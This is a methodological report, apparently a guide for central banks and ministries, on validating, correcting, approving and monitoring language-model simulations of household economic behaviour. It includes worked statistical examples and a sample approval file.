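A simulated central bank can hide much of the bias. Suppose it raises interest rates enough to cut spending by 0.3 for every point of income above 100. The error then levels off at about 5, but the simulated interest rate is higher than the real economy would require. A validator who checked only income would miss the error in the interest rate.

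Households can also become too similar over time. A long simulation produces more history than fits comfortably in a prompt, so the program repeatedly summarises it. *Scaling Multi-Agent Systems with Prospect-State Propagation* (2026) describes how these summaries lose individual details, such as who is struggling with a loan, and households begin to act alike. Trouble in a few households then stops spreading to the rest, and the simulated economy becomes too stable.

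A validator can measure how errors build up by starting the simulation from real data at many past dates and comparing its accuracy with that of a no-change baseline after one month, one year and three years. If the simulation is more accurate than the baseline after a month but less accurate after a year, the institution should not use it to forecast a year ahead.

### Why familiar patterns are weak evidence

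Researchers often judge a simulated economy by whether it reproduces known patterns. Li and colleagues tested theirs against the Phillips curve, in which wages rise more slowly when unemployment is high, and Okun's law, in which output grows more slowly when unemployment rises. Both correlations were negative, as expected: −0.62 for the Phillips curve and −0.92 for Okun's law. Li and colleagues report that older simulations with fixed rules got the Phillips curve wrong.

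Okun's law was bound to appear because every worker produces the same amount. If unemployment rises from 4% to 6%, the number of people working falls from 96 to 94 in every 100, so output falls by 2.1%. The same law would have appeared if people had tossed a coin each month to decide whether to work.

The Phillips curve is more informative, since it depends on how much people cut their spending, but the direction of its slope doesn't show how large the cut is. Suppose demand and the stock of goods are both 100, and then ten people stop working, leaving only 90 units available. Wages fall whether demand drops to 88 or to 60, so the curve slopes the right way in both cases. A ministry setting unemployment benefits would need to know which case is true.

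The language model may also be repeating what its training data contain about these patterns. The researchers deliberately put economic terms such as "deflation" in the prompts. When they added a sentence about the COVID-19 national emergency, simulated unemployment jumped, as it did in reality, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data cover the real jump. Forecasts for past periods suffer from the same leakage. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT's inflation forecasts matched standard methods when it forecast from past dates, but were largely inaccurate and out of date in real time.

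A simulation can reproduce a group's overall behaviour without reproducing how its members behave. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* compares simulated players with people in a large experiment using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating but everyone does better if all cooperate. The selected language model reproduced the way human cooperation fell at first and then levelled off. However, the simulated players differed too little from one another and responded to other players' cooperation differently from people. A policy that changed who plays with whom could therefore affect simulated players and real people differently.

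A validator can run two simple checks. The first is to replace the language model's answers with random numbers and rerun the economy. If the pattern survives, it comes from the program's equations and is not evidence about how households behave. The second is to rerun the economy with a different language model. When *Shachi* (2025) did this with *EconAgent*, the economies behaved differently, so at most one of them could have been right.

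### The Lucas critique

Simulated economies are most attractive for policies without a precedent, whose effects are also the hardest to predict. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their expectations and decisions when policy changes. Suppose a government has twice sent households a surprise £600, and each time they spent 30% of it within a month. It then announces that it will pay £600 every April. Households that expect the money can spend an extra £50 every month, so their spending may be no higher in April than in March. The 30% measured after the surprise payments is therefore a bad forecast for the regular one.

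Economists responded by building models from preferences, budgets and expectations, hoping that the preferences would stay the same when policy changed. Some researchers now think language models offer another solution. According to *AgentEconomist* (2026), simulated people can reason about new incentives, so they can respond plausibly to policies that are hard to capture with fixed rules, such as a universal basic income.

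This argument is partly right. If the prompt states that the £600 will come every April, a language model can take that into account, while an equation that always predicts 30% cannot. But the model's new answer may still be wrong, because developers trained it on text that people wrote under past policies, and its parameters stay fixed during the simulation. It is in effect a very flexible equation fitted to the past, so Lucas's objection still applies. The objection would be weaker if the model reasoned from stable preferences, but rewording a question can change its apparent attitude to risk.

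Karten and colleagues let simulated workers vote on who sets taxes, and argue that this mitigates the Lucas critique because the rules can evolve with the economy. Voting makes the simulated policy more flexible, but it provides no evidence that the workers react to a given policy as people would.

The prompt can also prevent simulated households from anticipating a policy. In *EconAgent*, the prompt includes the current interest rate but not the rule the central bank uses to set it. If the bank adopted a stricter rule, simulated households could not react until the rate changed, whereas real households might react to the announcement.

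The evidence on actual policies is mixed. The best models in *HouseholdBench* did about as well on policy-response tasks as on other tasks, which counts in their favour, but the real policies in those tasks were familiar. The Chinese tax cut was also a familiar kind of policy, and two of the three models predicted it would reduce spending. Neither result supports exempting language models from the Lucas critique.

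An institution can test the point on a small scale by describing both the surprise £600 and the annual £600 to people and to simulated households, then comparing how much each group's answers change between the two descriptions. If people say they would spend 30% of the surprise £600 in the first month but 10% of the annual £600, and simulated households say 30% for both, the simulation has failed, even though it matched people's answers about the surprise exactly.

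### When real households take advice from AI

Household behaviour can also shift without a change in policy. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, studied one possible cause in a July 2026 experiment that randomly assigned about 4,000 Americans to four groups. One group received information about past inflation, and another talked with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. A third group received both, and the control group received neither.

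Real households' spending responds to expected inflation much less than standard economic models predict. Gorodnichenko and Heil suspected that many people do not know how to act on their expectations. Someone who expects prices to rise could buy a car now, pay down a mortgage or move savings to another account, but may end up doing nothing.

Participants mostly asked the assistant about their household budgets, and it generally recommended cutting back. The conversation changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. It had little effect on how uncertain they were, how they explained inflation or how well they understood economic concepts.

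The human benchmark used to validate a simulation may change as households start to follow AI advice. Suppose a one-point rise in expected inflation raises this year's spending by 0.5% among households without AI advice and not at all among those that follow it. If 30% of households start following such advice, the average response falls to 0.35%. A simulation that matched the old benchmark would overstate the response by more than 40%.

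Advice could also change how much people save. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of adults to write their own requests for financial advice, then simulated what would happen if these adults followed the answers from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for life. Most would move closer to what life-cycle theory recommends, which is to save and borrow so that spending stays fairly steady from youth to retirement. The simulation assumes that people follow the advice, but many may ignore it.

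Institutions that simulate households should record when they collected their human benchmark, ask respondents whether they use AI for financial decisions, and compare those who do with those who don't. They should also watch for changes that affect many households at once. If millions of people consult the same assistant, an update to it could shift their spending in the same direction. A benchmark collected before the update would not show that shift.

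The participants in the experiment were people who received advice from an AI, so the results do not show that a language model can stand in for a household. They also do not show how far behaviour has already changed across the population, because the researchers arranged the conversations.

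## Correcting simulated answers with human data

A team whose simulation misses its pass mark can try to improve its results before abandoning it. The easiest methods change only the prompt. Changing the language model itself takes more skill and usually requires human data. The team can also leave the simulation unchanged and correct its average answer using answers from a sample of real people.

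### Changing the prompt

The evidence for using more detailed personas is weak, though they are the obvious first step. Of the models Cook and colleagues tested, only Gemma 3 responded strongly to personas in the dictator game. None did in the job search, where differences among personas explained about 1% of the variation in Gemma 3's answers and about 6% at most in any other model's. The researchers had expected a description of someone's life to convey how patient or cautious that person was.

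Reframing the question, as in the currency-trade version of the dictator game, had a larger effect. But the researchers found these reframings by trial and error and could not control how far the offers moved. A reframing that pushes nearly every offer to zero also creates a new error, because some people do share.

A team that already has some real survey results can put them in the prompt. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate what share of a population would choose each answer, then calculated how many randomly chosen people would give an equally accurate estimate. On 246 questions from weekly American polls, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were as accurate as those from 31.2 people. Adding the estimates of twelve other models raised this number only to 32.7, because the models mostly made the same errors. Showing Fable 5.2 the real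 results for three other questions from the same survey raised it to 38.5, and showing it the results for half the survey raised it to 50.5.

The gain was largest for subgroups. On its own, the strongest model estimated the answers of a demographic or political group about as accurately as a survey of 27 of its members. When the prompt included the result for the whole population, the equivalent survey size rose to 163. A central bank with a reliable national average but few low-income respondents could try including that average in the prompt when it simulates low-income households, although these results come from opinion polls and household finances may be harder to predict.

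### Changing the model's internal states

Cook and colleagues also changed the numbers that a model computes between reading a prompt and answering it. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in only a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" in one and "a fair and equitable agent" in the other. The difference between the model's internal states for the two prompts gives a direction, called a control vector, that roughly represents self-interest as opposed to fairness. Adding a multiple of it at each step shifts the answer:

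new state = original state + *s* × control vector

A high *s* moved offers in the dictator game towards zero, and a negative *s* moved them towards half. The vector worked on the ordinary game even though the researchers had built it from the currency version. Gemma 3, which otherwise offered nothing, made more equal offers at extreme settings.

Patience was harder to change. The researchers could vary Phi 4's discount factor widely, but only up to about 0.85, which they consider lower than a person's. Gemma 3's discount factor did not change at all.

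This method needs an open-weight model, because vendors of proprietary models do not give customers access to internal states. It also needs a human benchmark for choosing the value of *s*. A team could adjust *s* until the simulated average matched the human average, but that would not correct which households are generous or patient.

### Fine-tuning on human answers

Fine-tuning trains the model on people's actual answers. *HouseholdBench* fine-tunes two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.6-27B, on 100,702 records from the 18 tasks that involve no policy or shock, with at most 6,000 records from each task. It excludes the 14 policy-response tasks from training to test whether any improvement carries over to them. It also tries averaging 16 predictions for each household.

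The table shows the relative error on numeric tasks, where the no-change baseline scores 1.

| | Ordinary tasks, before training | After | Policy-response tasks, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, one prediction | 1.14 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.30 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, average of 16 | 1.11 | 0.87 | 1.31 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, one prediction | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.18 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, average of 16 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

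On ordinary tasks, training and averaging together took the small model from well behind the baseline to slightly ahead of Fable 5.1, which scored 0.89. Training made the larger model's single predictions worse but improved its average of 16, probably because a model trained on individual people's answers learns to vary its answers as people do. A single draw from a wide range is a poor forecast for a particular household, but averaging removes most of the randomness. Averaging is unsuitable when a team needs a realistic spread of answers, because the average of 16 independent draws varies only a quarter as much as a single draw.

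The results for policy-response tasks are less encouraging than the claim in the paper's summary that the improvements generalise. The small model improved, but even with averaging its error was 13% higher than that of a forecast that nobody would respond. The larger model got slightly worse. Both models improved on the three categorical policy tasks, but a ministry that wants to know how much households will spend has little reason to fine-tune a model on their ordinary behaviour, at least by this method.

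A team can also train a model to have a particular preference. Buchanan and Foster did this with the smaller Llama 3.1 model, whose risk aversion, γ, started at about 0.009, using targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045. For each pair of investments in the training data, they calculated the odds that someone with the target preference would choose the first one, then adjusted the model to bring its odds closer to these. On new pairs, the trained models had γ values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. These misses are too small to matter in practice, though the researchers' standard errors contradict their statement that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals.

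Training to 0.0045 would change the model's choices. In the earlier example of investments returning 6% and 11%, the original model would choose the safer one and the trained model the riskier. But the researchers picked the target themselves, so the result shows that a team can set a model's preference without showing that any household shares it. To match households, a team would first have to estimate γ from people's choices. For simple investments, it could then use that estimate in the formula without the language model. Buchanan and Foster did not test whether the new preference carried over to other kinds of decision.

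### Correcting the average with a matched sample

The last method accepts that the simulated answers are wrong and measures by how much. Statisticians call it prediction-powered inference. According to Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, it follows the logic of a much older survey method, the difference estimator. In its simplest form:

estimate = mean of many simulated answers + mean gap (human answer − simulated answer) in a small sample

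Suppose a ministry simulates 10,000 households that represent the population and asks what share of some extra income they would spend. The average answer is 0.35. The ministry then asks 400 real people the same question and simulates each of them from their own characteristics, with the same model and prompt. The real people average 0.08 and their simulated counterparts 0.36, so the mean gap is −0.28. Adding this gap to 0.35 gives a corrected estimate of 0.07.

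The survey alone would have given 0.08. The correction lowers this slightly because the simulated versions of the 400 people spent a little more than the simulated population did, which suggests that the sample happened to include too many high spenders. The simulation contributes only this adjustment to the level set by the human answers.

How much it helps depends on how much the gaps vary. If human answers have a standard deviation of 0.30, the variance of the survey's average is 0.30² / 400. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the simulated answers one of 0.20, the variance of the corrected estimate is:

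0.25² / 400 + 0.20² / 10,000

This is about 29% smaller. A survey without the simulation would need about 560 people, roughly 40% more, to be as precise. The 95% margin of error falls from 2.9 percentage points to 2.5, which may still be too wide. To estimate the effect of a transfer to within 20% when the spending share is 7%, the ministry needs a margin of about 1.3 points. That would take almost 1,600 people with the correction and just over 2,000 without it.

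The example assumes a generous correlation of about 0.56 between each person's answer and the simulated one. The average in the 19 studies of digital twins was 0.20. At that correlation, with the other figures unchanged, the gaps would have a standard deviation of about 0.33, larger than that of the human answers themselves. The corrected estimate from 400 people would then be only as precise as an estimate from about 335 people without the simulation, so the ministry would do better to use the 400 human answers alone.

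A weight, λ, prevents this loss:

estimate = λ × mean simulated answer + mean of (human answer − λ × simulated answer)

Setting λ to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 gives the survey estimate alone. The best value is low when the simulation predicts individuals badly. With the best λ and a very large number of simulated answers, the survey sample is worth 1 / (1 − *r*²) times its actual size, where *r* is the correlation between simulated and human answers. A correlation of 0.20 therefore adds 4% to the effective sample size. The Bank of England researchers' simulation, with correlations of 0.07 at best, would have added about half a percent.

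Tests on real surveys have found gains of about this size. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used four small models to simulate answers to three American survey questions, on calories eaten, living standards and the Supreme Court, with two kinds of prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning. Without correction, the average error was between 35% and 86%, depending on the method. Correcting with 100 human answers and the best λ reduced it to between 3% and 5%. But adding the simulated answers increased the effective sample by only 1% to 7% on average. The best λ averaged 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 for the three questions, so the corrected estimates relied mostly on the human answers. With λ fixed at 1, the effective sample shrank by 32% to 43%.

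Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys, using census data on more than three million people in place of the 10,000 simulated households. With the best language models, the survey averages were as precise as if about 3% more people had responded. With ordinary statistical models trained on human answers, the equivalent increase was 7% to 12%. Gains were usually smaller for differences between groups than for averages, which matters to a central bank that wants to compare tenants with owners.

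A single correction for everyone can also make some groups less accurate. When Krsteski and colleagues corrected the calorie estimates, the error for men fell from 13.9% to 8.7%, but the error for women rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. Measuring the gap separately for each group avoids this, if the sample includes enough people from each.

Human answers are scarce, so it matters where a team uses them. Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 answers between fine-tuning and correction, and the error was lowest when only 200 went to fine-tuning. The same answers cannot serve both purposes, because a model fits the answers it was trained on unusually well, and the gap between simulated and human answers would look too small. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) studies how to divide a fixed number of human answers among several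 questions before the survey starts. The basic principle is to ask more people the questions where the gaps vary more. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.10 on one question and 0.30 on another, collecting 100 answers to the first and 300 to the second gives a total variance 20% lower than collecting 200 to each.

### What the correction assumes

The 400 people and the 10,000 simulated households must represent the same population, and the team must measure their characteristics in the same way. If the survey records income before tax and the data for the simulated households record it after tax, the two sets of simulated answers are not comparable and the errors no longer cancel. The team must also finalize the model and the prompt before looking at the 400 answers. The usual margins of error become unreliable when the sample is very small.

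The method also does not correct for people who refuse to take part. If households in financial trouble tend to ignore the survey, the mean gap describes only the households that answered, and enlarging the simulation will not show how the others would have answered.

Simulated answers are harder to correct when a policy is untried. Suppose the ministry is considering a voucher that expires after three months, and simulated households say they would spend 60% of it on things they would not otherwise have bought. Subtracting the 28-point gap from the earlier question gives 32%, but there is no reason to expect the gap to be the same. The ministry could ask 400 people the voucher question and use their answers to correct the simulated estimate of what people say they would do. But a survey cannot measure the gap between simulated and actual behaviour, because nobody has received a voucher yet.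 A trial could measure that gap for the households that took part, but not any effect that giving vouchers to everyone would have on prices.

### Contaminated human samples

All these methods assume that the human answers come from people who read the question and answered honestly. This is often untrue of the cheapest samples, which come from opt-in panels. Anyone can join these panels to earn small rewards, and some members click through surveys as fast as possible or have software answer for them.

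Pew Research Center tested for bogus answers in an opt-in survey of 11,114 Americans in November 2024. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports that 10% said they had visited the International Space Station and 6% said they used a social media platform that Pew had invented. Eighteen percent gave an impossible answer to at least one of four trap questions. About 1% of the written answers looked AI-generated, but Pew could spot only the obvious cases, and AI systems have improved a great deal since 2024.

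Mercer compared three ways of removing bogus respondents. One measure of success was the share who answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions, which almost no honest person would do.

| Method | Respondents removed | Share of the rest answering yes to ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 7% |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% |
| A commercial screening service | 48% | 2% |
| Matching names and addresses to voter records | 64% | 12% |

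Matching respondents to voter records made the data worse because many honest people declined to give their names and addresses, while some bogus respondents gave details that matched a real voter. Trap questions worked about as well as the commercial service and cost almost nothing. Mercer thinks surveys that recruit people offline by random sampling generally don't have a problem with bogus respondents, since nobody can volunteer for them.

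Answers written by AI are especially harmful here because they can resemble the simulated ones. If a chatbot answered for 40 of the ministry's 400 people and gave the same answers as the simulation, those 40 gaps would be zero. The mean gap would shrink from −0.28 to about −0.25, and the corrected estimate would rise from 7% to about 10%. The simulation would also look more accurate than it was. A team should therefore ask how a panel recruits its members before using it for validation, fine-tuning or correction.

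### When something simpler is better

If an institution has plenty of past answers to the same question, it should usually start with a statistical model. On the ordinary numeric tasks in *HouseholdBench*, boosted trees had a lower relative error (0.84) than the fine-tuned language models (0.87). The trees had more training data, but they also cost far less to run. Their predictions can replace simulated answers in the correction formula.

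A recent survey that asked the same question is better still. Among the polls that Bang and colleagues studied, 44 questions appeared twice within five weeks. The earlier result predicted the later one as accurately as a survey of 286 people would, while models without access to the earlier result were only as accurate as surveys of 18 to 86 people.

When there is no earlier survey, a small new one may be enough. Across 250 recent poll questions, each of the sixteen models was as informative as a sample of between 7 and 49 people. Wu and colleagues quote an online panel price of $1 to $5 a person, so 49 more respondents would cost at most $245, though a panel recruited by random sampling would cost more. The sample sizes are averages over many questions, and a simulation can be much less informative on the question the institution needs answered. With a systematic error of 0.28 and human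 answers that have a standard deviation of 0.30, the ministry's uncorrected simulation is as informative as 0.30² / 0.28², or about one person.

Language models have a clearer advantage when a question is new. Wei and Zhu compared predictions of how people rate their own health. GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.44, compared with 0.33 for a statistical model trained on 100 answers and 0.46 for one trained on 1,000. An institution that has asked only 100 people a new question could therefore get more precision from the language model, as long as it uses those people's answers to correct the result.

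## Approving, monitoring and withdrawing a simulation

Once a team has tested a simulation and corrected it as far as it can, someone has to decide what colleagues may use it for. A simulation can suit one use and not another, so the institution should approve or refuse each use separately.

### Who decides

The official who needs the result should state what it will be used for and how much error is acceptable for that decision. The developers run the tests and write the approval file. A validator who did not help build the simulation, and who reports to a different manager, then challenges the tests and gives a written opinion. Someone else should sign the approval, ideally a senior economist with no deadline that depends on the result. If the signatory overrules the validator, the file should include the validator's opinion and the reason for overruling it, and the committee that uses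 the results should see both.

Internal auditors can check that people followed these steps, but the Federal Reserve's guidance does not expect auditors to repeat the validation. A small research department may not have four suitable people. For a low-stakes use, one colleague from another team could both validate and sign, but for a transfer worth billions the institution should bring in an outside expert.

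### A completed file

This example continues with the ministry that simulated 10,000 households and put the same question to 400 people. All the details are invented.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Uses requested | 1. Set the size of a one-off transfer that should raise total spending by £10 billion, give or take 20%. 2. Choose ten of 24 draft questions for a household survey. |
| People | Requested by the director of fiscal policy, built by the household modelling team, validated by an economist from the statistics office, signed by the chief economist |
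| Model version | The vendor's version dated 14 September 2026, run from 2 to 4 November 2026 |
| Full prompts | Attached word for word, with the persona data and the code that turns answers into numbers |
| Settings | Temperature 1, one answer per persona, answer options in random order; 140 of 10,000 answers were unusable and the team requested them again |
| Human benchmark | 400 adults from a randomly recruited panel, October 2026, with a record of who uses AI for financial decisions |
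| Result for use 1 | People would spend 8%, their simulated counterparts 36%. Corrected estimate: 7%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Pass mark: 1.3 points. |
| Result for use 2 | The simulated top ten included nine of the ten questions that ranked highest in a pilot with people. Pass mark: eight. |
| Subgroups, use 1 | Savings under £1,000 (100 people): 17% for people, 39% simulated. Everyone else (300 people): 5% and 35%. |
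| Known biases | Spending too high in both groups; gap between the groups 4 points instead of 12; variance of answers 0.44 of the human variance |
| Decision | Use 1 refused, with or without the correction. Use 2 approved. |
| Expiry date | 31 May 2027, or earlier if the vendor changes or retires the version |
| Fallback | Use 1: a survey of about 2,050 people, checked against recorded spending after earlier transfers. Use 2: a pilot with people. |

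The corrected estimate's margin of error, 4.5% to 9.5%, justifies refusing it, though the developers might object that 7% is close to what people said. If the share is 7%, the textbook formula implies a transfer of £133 billion, which is reason enough to consider another policy. Across the margin of error, that transfer would raise spending by between £6 billion and £14 billion, and the ministry can accept only £8 billion to £12 billion. Surveying about 2,050 people would narrow the margin enough without any simulation, and would cost at most about $10,000 at ordinary online panel prices.

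A simulation's file can easily omit the number of unusable answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) warns that a researcher who asks a small model for a whole distribution of answers may lose most of the sample without noticing. The remaining personas may also differ from those lost, which would bias the average.

### When the vendor changes the model

A simulation that runs on a vendor's model can change while its prompts stay the same. The first well-documented case dates from 2023. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, ran the same prompt for their 0-to-100 ratings of political and social groups in April, June and July. OpenAI replaced the default version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on 25 June. These lines describe how the later ratings compared with the April ones:

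June rating = 4.6 + 0.93 × April rating

July rating = 19 + 0.75 × April rating

The June difference was no larger than chance would produce. But by July, a group that had scored 20 in April would score 34 on average, and one that had scored 80 would score 79, so the gap had shrunk from 60 points to 45. An analyst who didn't know about the update might have reported that Americans had become much less hostile to one another in three months. OpenAI withdrew the old version after September 2023, so nobody can repeat the April run.

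Model updates can also change the simulated responses of one group and not another. In *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025) asked three successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as men or as women and rate how harmful various claims were. For claims about abortion, the first update changed the simulated men's ratings by 1.25 points and left the simulated women's almost unchanged, so the gap between them fell from 2.09 points to 1.09. Even the ratings of harmless statements such as "A circle is round" changed between versions.

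Those models are now very old, but newer ones have the same problem. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared 47 language models with 263 Lithuanian employees on a survey about work. Each model was scored from 0 to 1 on how closely its answers matched the employees', including the spread of answers and the links between questions. In eight of ten product lines, the newest release scored lower than its predecessor, and in five of those the drop was larger than chance would explain. No new release improved by more than chance would explain. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 0.61, while Opus 4.8 scored 0.74.

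The size of that drop is uncertain, because most of it came from the least reliable of the score's five components. Without that component, Opus lost only 0.02. Three of the product lines also changed model size as well as version. But even without the unreliable component, the newest release scored lower in nine of the ten lines. The researchers suggest that companies may train newer assistants to give moderate answers, which would make simulated people too alike, but they did not test this.

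None of these three studies covers household finances. The closest evidence is the Bank of England researchers' finding that later OpenAI models gave higher answers about UK inflation when the prompt included no prices. Together, the cases justify treating every new version as an untested model, even if it is much better at other work.

The validator usually can't find out what changed. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, point out that a commercial system may add hidden instructions to the user's prompt, filter the output and use other components around the language model. A change in any of these can change the answers. Vendors also rarely disclose their training data, so the validator cannot rule out leakage by inspecting it.

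Some teams ask a model for probabilities because its direct answers vary too little. If a closed model writes that a household has a 30% chance of moving, that figure is generated text and may not match the probabilities the model computes internally. The team can still use such figures, but only after checking them against data from real people.

### Three ways to limit the dependence

| Response | What it achieves | What it leaves unsolved | Main cost |
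|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the vendor's version | Keeps the named model the same between runs | Retirement, and changes in hidden components | A full revalidation when the vendor retires the version |
| Run an open-weight model in-house | Keeps the model for as long as the institution wants | Undisclosed training data in many cases, and ageing knowledge | Hardware, skilled staff and often some accuracy |
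| Repeat a reference test | Reveals a change soon after it happens | The old answers are still lost | A few dollars a run, plus staff time |

A team that wants to keep using one version of a model should request it by its full name, because the "latest" label that some vendors offer moves to each new release automatically. Using the full name does not guarantee continued access. In March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues wrote that they knew of no vendor that let users choose an exact version, promised lasting access to it and gave assurances about both. During Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's short study, one model became unavailable before they had finished using it, and another began to accept fewer questions per request.

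An open-weight model avoids this, provided the institution keeps its own copy. Michaelov and colleagues also recommend recording the software and hardware, because both can affect the answers. Bisbee and colleagues note the cost of computing time and the extra programming skill that such models require. Open-weight models may also be less accurate, as their results in *HouseholdBench* suggest. A frozen model will also give the same answers in 2030 as in 2026, even if households have changed.

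An in-house model is probably worth the expense for a simulation that fills gaps in a survey year after year. For drafting questions, a fixed version of a vendor's model and a monthly reference test should be enough.

### What to monitor

The prompts in the reference test, including the economic facts they contain, never change. The team runs the test twice on the day of approval to see how much the answers vary by chance, then repeats it every month. Suppose one persona's repeated answers have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the test uses 400 personas. The averages of two runs should then differ by less than about 1.4 points 95% of the time, and a larger difference suggests the model has changed. At 0.6 cents per simulated respondent, each run costs $2.40. It is also useful to include a few statements with obvious answers, like the one about the circle.

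This test can't show whether the simulation still matches people. Neumann and colleagues note that without regular human surveys, it is hard to know whether a shift in simulated opinions reflects a real change in attitudes or a change in the model. The institution therefore also needs a small recurring survey, with the simulation's prompts updated to the same date:

drift = (simulated average − human average) now − (the same difference at approval)

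If individual gaps between simulated and human answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, and each survey covers 400 people, the margin of error on the drift is about 3.5 points. Detecting a drift of 1.3 points, the ministry's pass mark, would take about 2,800 people in each survey. This is another reason to refuse the first use, because the ministry could not afford surveys large enough to check whether its approval was still justified.

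Monitoring the second use is cheaper because the survey already collects human answers to the chosen questions, though not to those the simulation rejected. The ministry can include two randomly chosen rejected questions in each round to check whether the simulation is screening out good ones.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The vendor announces a new version or a retirement date | Test the new version in full while the old one is still available |
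| The reference test moves by more than chance | Set aside all results since the last normal run and retest |
| The team changes the prompt, personas or settings | Retest the averages, the spread and the match with individuals |
| A new policy regime begins, such as annual payments in place of one-off ones, or prices jump | Collect new human answers before using more results |
| The error, or its drift, goes beyond the pass mark | Withdraw the approval for that use and switch to the fallback |
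| A colleague wants to use the results for something else | Open a new file |

The third trigger is a change that appears to improve the simulation. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) compared six prompts on three models, using 340 people's answers to two questions. A prompt that brought simulated answers closer to those of the individuals being simulated could make the overall distribution less accurate. The evidence is narrow, but checking both individual agreement and the overall distribution takes little extra work once the human answers are available.

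When the institution withdraws a simulation, it should tell everyone who has relied on the results since the last successful test, so the file must list the users. The team should test the fallback before it is needed. Approval should lapse on the expiry date unless somebody renews it, because a busy team will otherwise keep using a simulation that nobody has checked.

### When several institutions use the same model

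Three of the four main studies of simulated inflation expectations used GPT-4.1 or its smaller version. If central banks and ministries adopt these methods, many could make the same errors.

Such errors can reinforce each other. Suppose the ministry had trusted its uncorrected simulation, in which households spend 35% of a transfer. It would have sent £18.6 billion, expecting total spending to rise by £10 billion. A central bank using the same language model would have expected the same £10 billion rise and might have raised interest rates enough to remove £4 billion of it. If households actually spend 7%, the transfer would have added only £1.4 billion, and the two policies together would have reduced spending by £2.6 billion. A central bank that had surveyed people itself would have had no reason to raise rates.

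A bank might use simulated borrowers to predict how customers will react to higher mortgage payments, and its supervisor might check the prediction with a simulation of its own. If both simulations use the same language model, their agreement is poor evidence that either is right. An update by the model's vendor could also shift both results on the same day, and the supervisor could mistake this for a change in borrowers' behaviour.

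Adding related models may not help because, as Neumann and colleagues warn, they share training data and have had similar safety training. Institutions should at least tell one another which models they use, and supervisors should ask firms which models they use. Institutions could also share the cost of human surveys. Four institutions that study the same population could each pay to survey 700 people and together have the 2,800 needed to detect a drift of 1.3 points.

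### Telling readers that the households were simulated

A reader who sees "households expect 4% inflation" will assume that someone surveyed households. In March the news site Axios reported that "a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses", using findings from Aaru, a company that simulates survey respondents. According to Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls*, the article did not mention that the respondents were simulated.

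Pew Research Center has taken the opposite approach and tells readers that it does not use synthetic opinion at all. "Real people, not machines, answer our surveys," writes Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*. An institution that does publish simulated results could use a statement like this one:

> No households answered this question. We used a language model (name and version), run from 2 to 4 November 2026, to predict their answers. It predicted that they would spend 36% of the payment. When we asked 400 people, they said 8%.

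Morris and colleagues describe synthetic samples as predictions of public opinion, not measurements of it. It is therefore best to write that a simulation "predicts" households' answers, and to use words such as "respondents" and "said" only for people.

The institution should also not publish an ordinary margin of error for simulated answers. For the ministry's 10,000 simulated households, that margin would be about 0.4 percentage points, although the average was wrong by 28 points. If the institution has compared the simulated answers with real people's answers, it should publish the error it found. Otherwise, it should tell readers that the error is unknown. It should put the word "simulated" in the headline and every chart title, because newspapers often reprint charts without their notes.
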